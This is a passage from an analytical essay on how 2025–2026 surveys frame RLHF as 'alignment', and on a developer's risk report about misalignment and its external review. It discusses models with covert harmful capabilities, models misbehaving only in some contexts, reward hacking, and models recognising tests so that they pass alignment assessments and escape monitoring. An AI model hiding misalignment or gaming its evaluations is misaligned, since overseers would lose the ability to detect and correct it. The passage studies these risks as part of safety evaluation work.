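Christiano's 2026 view of the pace of AI progress affects his 2023 defence of RLHF, because a basic solution is valuable as a first step if there is time to take the next ones. In 2023, he thought that solving the tractable problems gave a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman systems, and that most useful safety work would come once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. If he is right about the pace in 2026, that period has arrived and may be short. Meanwhile, the methods meant to build on RLHF, such as debate, have produced mixed results.

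### How recent surveys and textbooks use the word

The surveys and textbooks of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the older usage of "alignment". *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* places its alignment phase between pretraining and training for reasoning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* warns that the word has several meanings but devotes its chapter on alignment to fine-tuning on instructions and preferences. A student could finish it without learning how to tell whether a trained model pursues the intended goal.

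In their 2025 technical survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal describe RLHF as still the dominant method for alignment. They list reward hacking and the difficulty of collecting feedback at scale among the persistent challenges, and Casper and colleagues also catalogued both. But they treat these as problems for better algorithms and feedback to solve, and they still organise the survey by reward modelling, type of feedback and optimisation method. Chaudhari and colleagues had already noticed a similar tendency in 2024, when they complained that most research was refining the components of RLHF instead of asking why it works and where it must fail.

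The clearest change is the Salesforce survey's new title, in which "post-training" has replaced "alignment". The new term describes when the training happens without implying that the result is aligned, which is at least part of what Kirk and colleagues asked for. The reviews may not have caused the change, however. By 2025, developers were also using reinforcement learning to improve mathematics and programming, with rewards that a program can check, and "alignment" was a poor name for that.

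Outside the technical surveys, people still encounter the idea that RLHF defines alignment. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest? RLHF as Survey Design and Content Moderation* (2026) reports that RLHF is seen as "the primary mechanism" for aligning language models with human values, and argues that the preferences it collects are less free and less varied than this suggests. Three years after the review by Casper and colleagues set out to correct this view of RLHF, critics still expected their readers to hold it.

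### What a developer relies on when it has to argue for safety

A company that has to explain why its models will not cause a catastrophe must decide how much to rely on the stage of training that a survey can simply label "alignment". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, which builds its argument from eight numbered claims.

Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from the misbehaviour it knows about, and it considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice very unlikely. It also addresses models that misbehave only in certain contexts, and argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

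RLHF has no numbered claim of its own. Training is the subject of one of four arguments for the claim about unnoticed misalignment, where Anthropic judges it "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes produced such a problem. The method surveys treat training as the source of alignment, while Anthropic here has to consider it as a possible source of misalignment. The argument about training takes about four pages, compared with nine for the one about covert capabilities, six for the assessment of the finished models, and ten for the main claim about safeguards. Page counts are a crude measure, but training is clearly one layer among several.

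The four arguments may also share blind spots. Anthropic concludes that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", although each argument alone supports "unlikely" at most. Combining them can justify the stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that two investigations would each miss the problem half the time. If both find nothing and their failures are unrelated, the chance falls to about 6%. If both would miss the problem in the same cases, the chance falls only to 11%, the same as after one investigation.

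A model that can tell when it is being tested could cause this kind of shared failure. It might pass its alignment assessment, and if earlier models had the same ability, Anthropic's good experience with them would be weaker evidence too. Anthropic lists among the section's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected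 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review also tested private disclosure to auditors, which Casper and colleagues had proposed. Jurkovic and colleagues had narrow access, working only from Anthropic's internal report. They described their review as relatively lightweight and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expected different terms for future reviews because Anthropic had since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

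Anthropic is only one developer, but its report and METR's review both treat alignment as something to establish by investigating a finished model, as the critical reviews recommended. The layer of the safety argument that METR trusted most will weaken as models improve. If future models can cause serious harm covertly, the argument will depend on the alignment training, tests and monitoring that METR's reviewers found less convincing.
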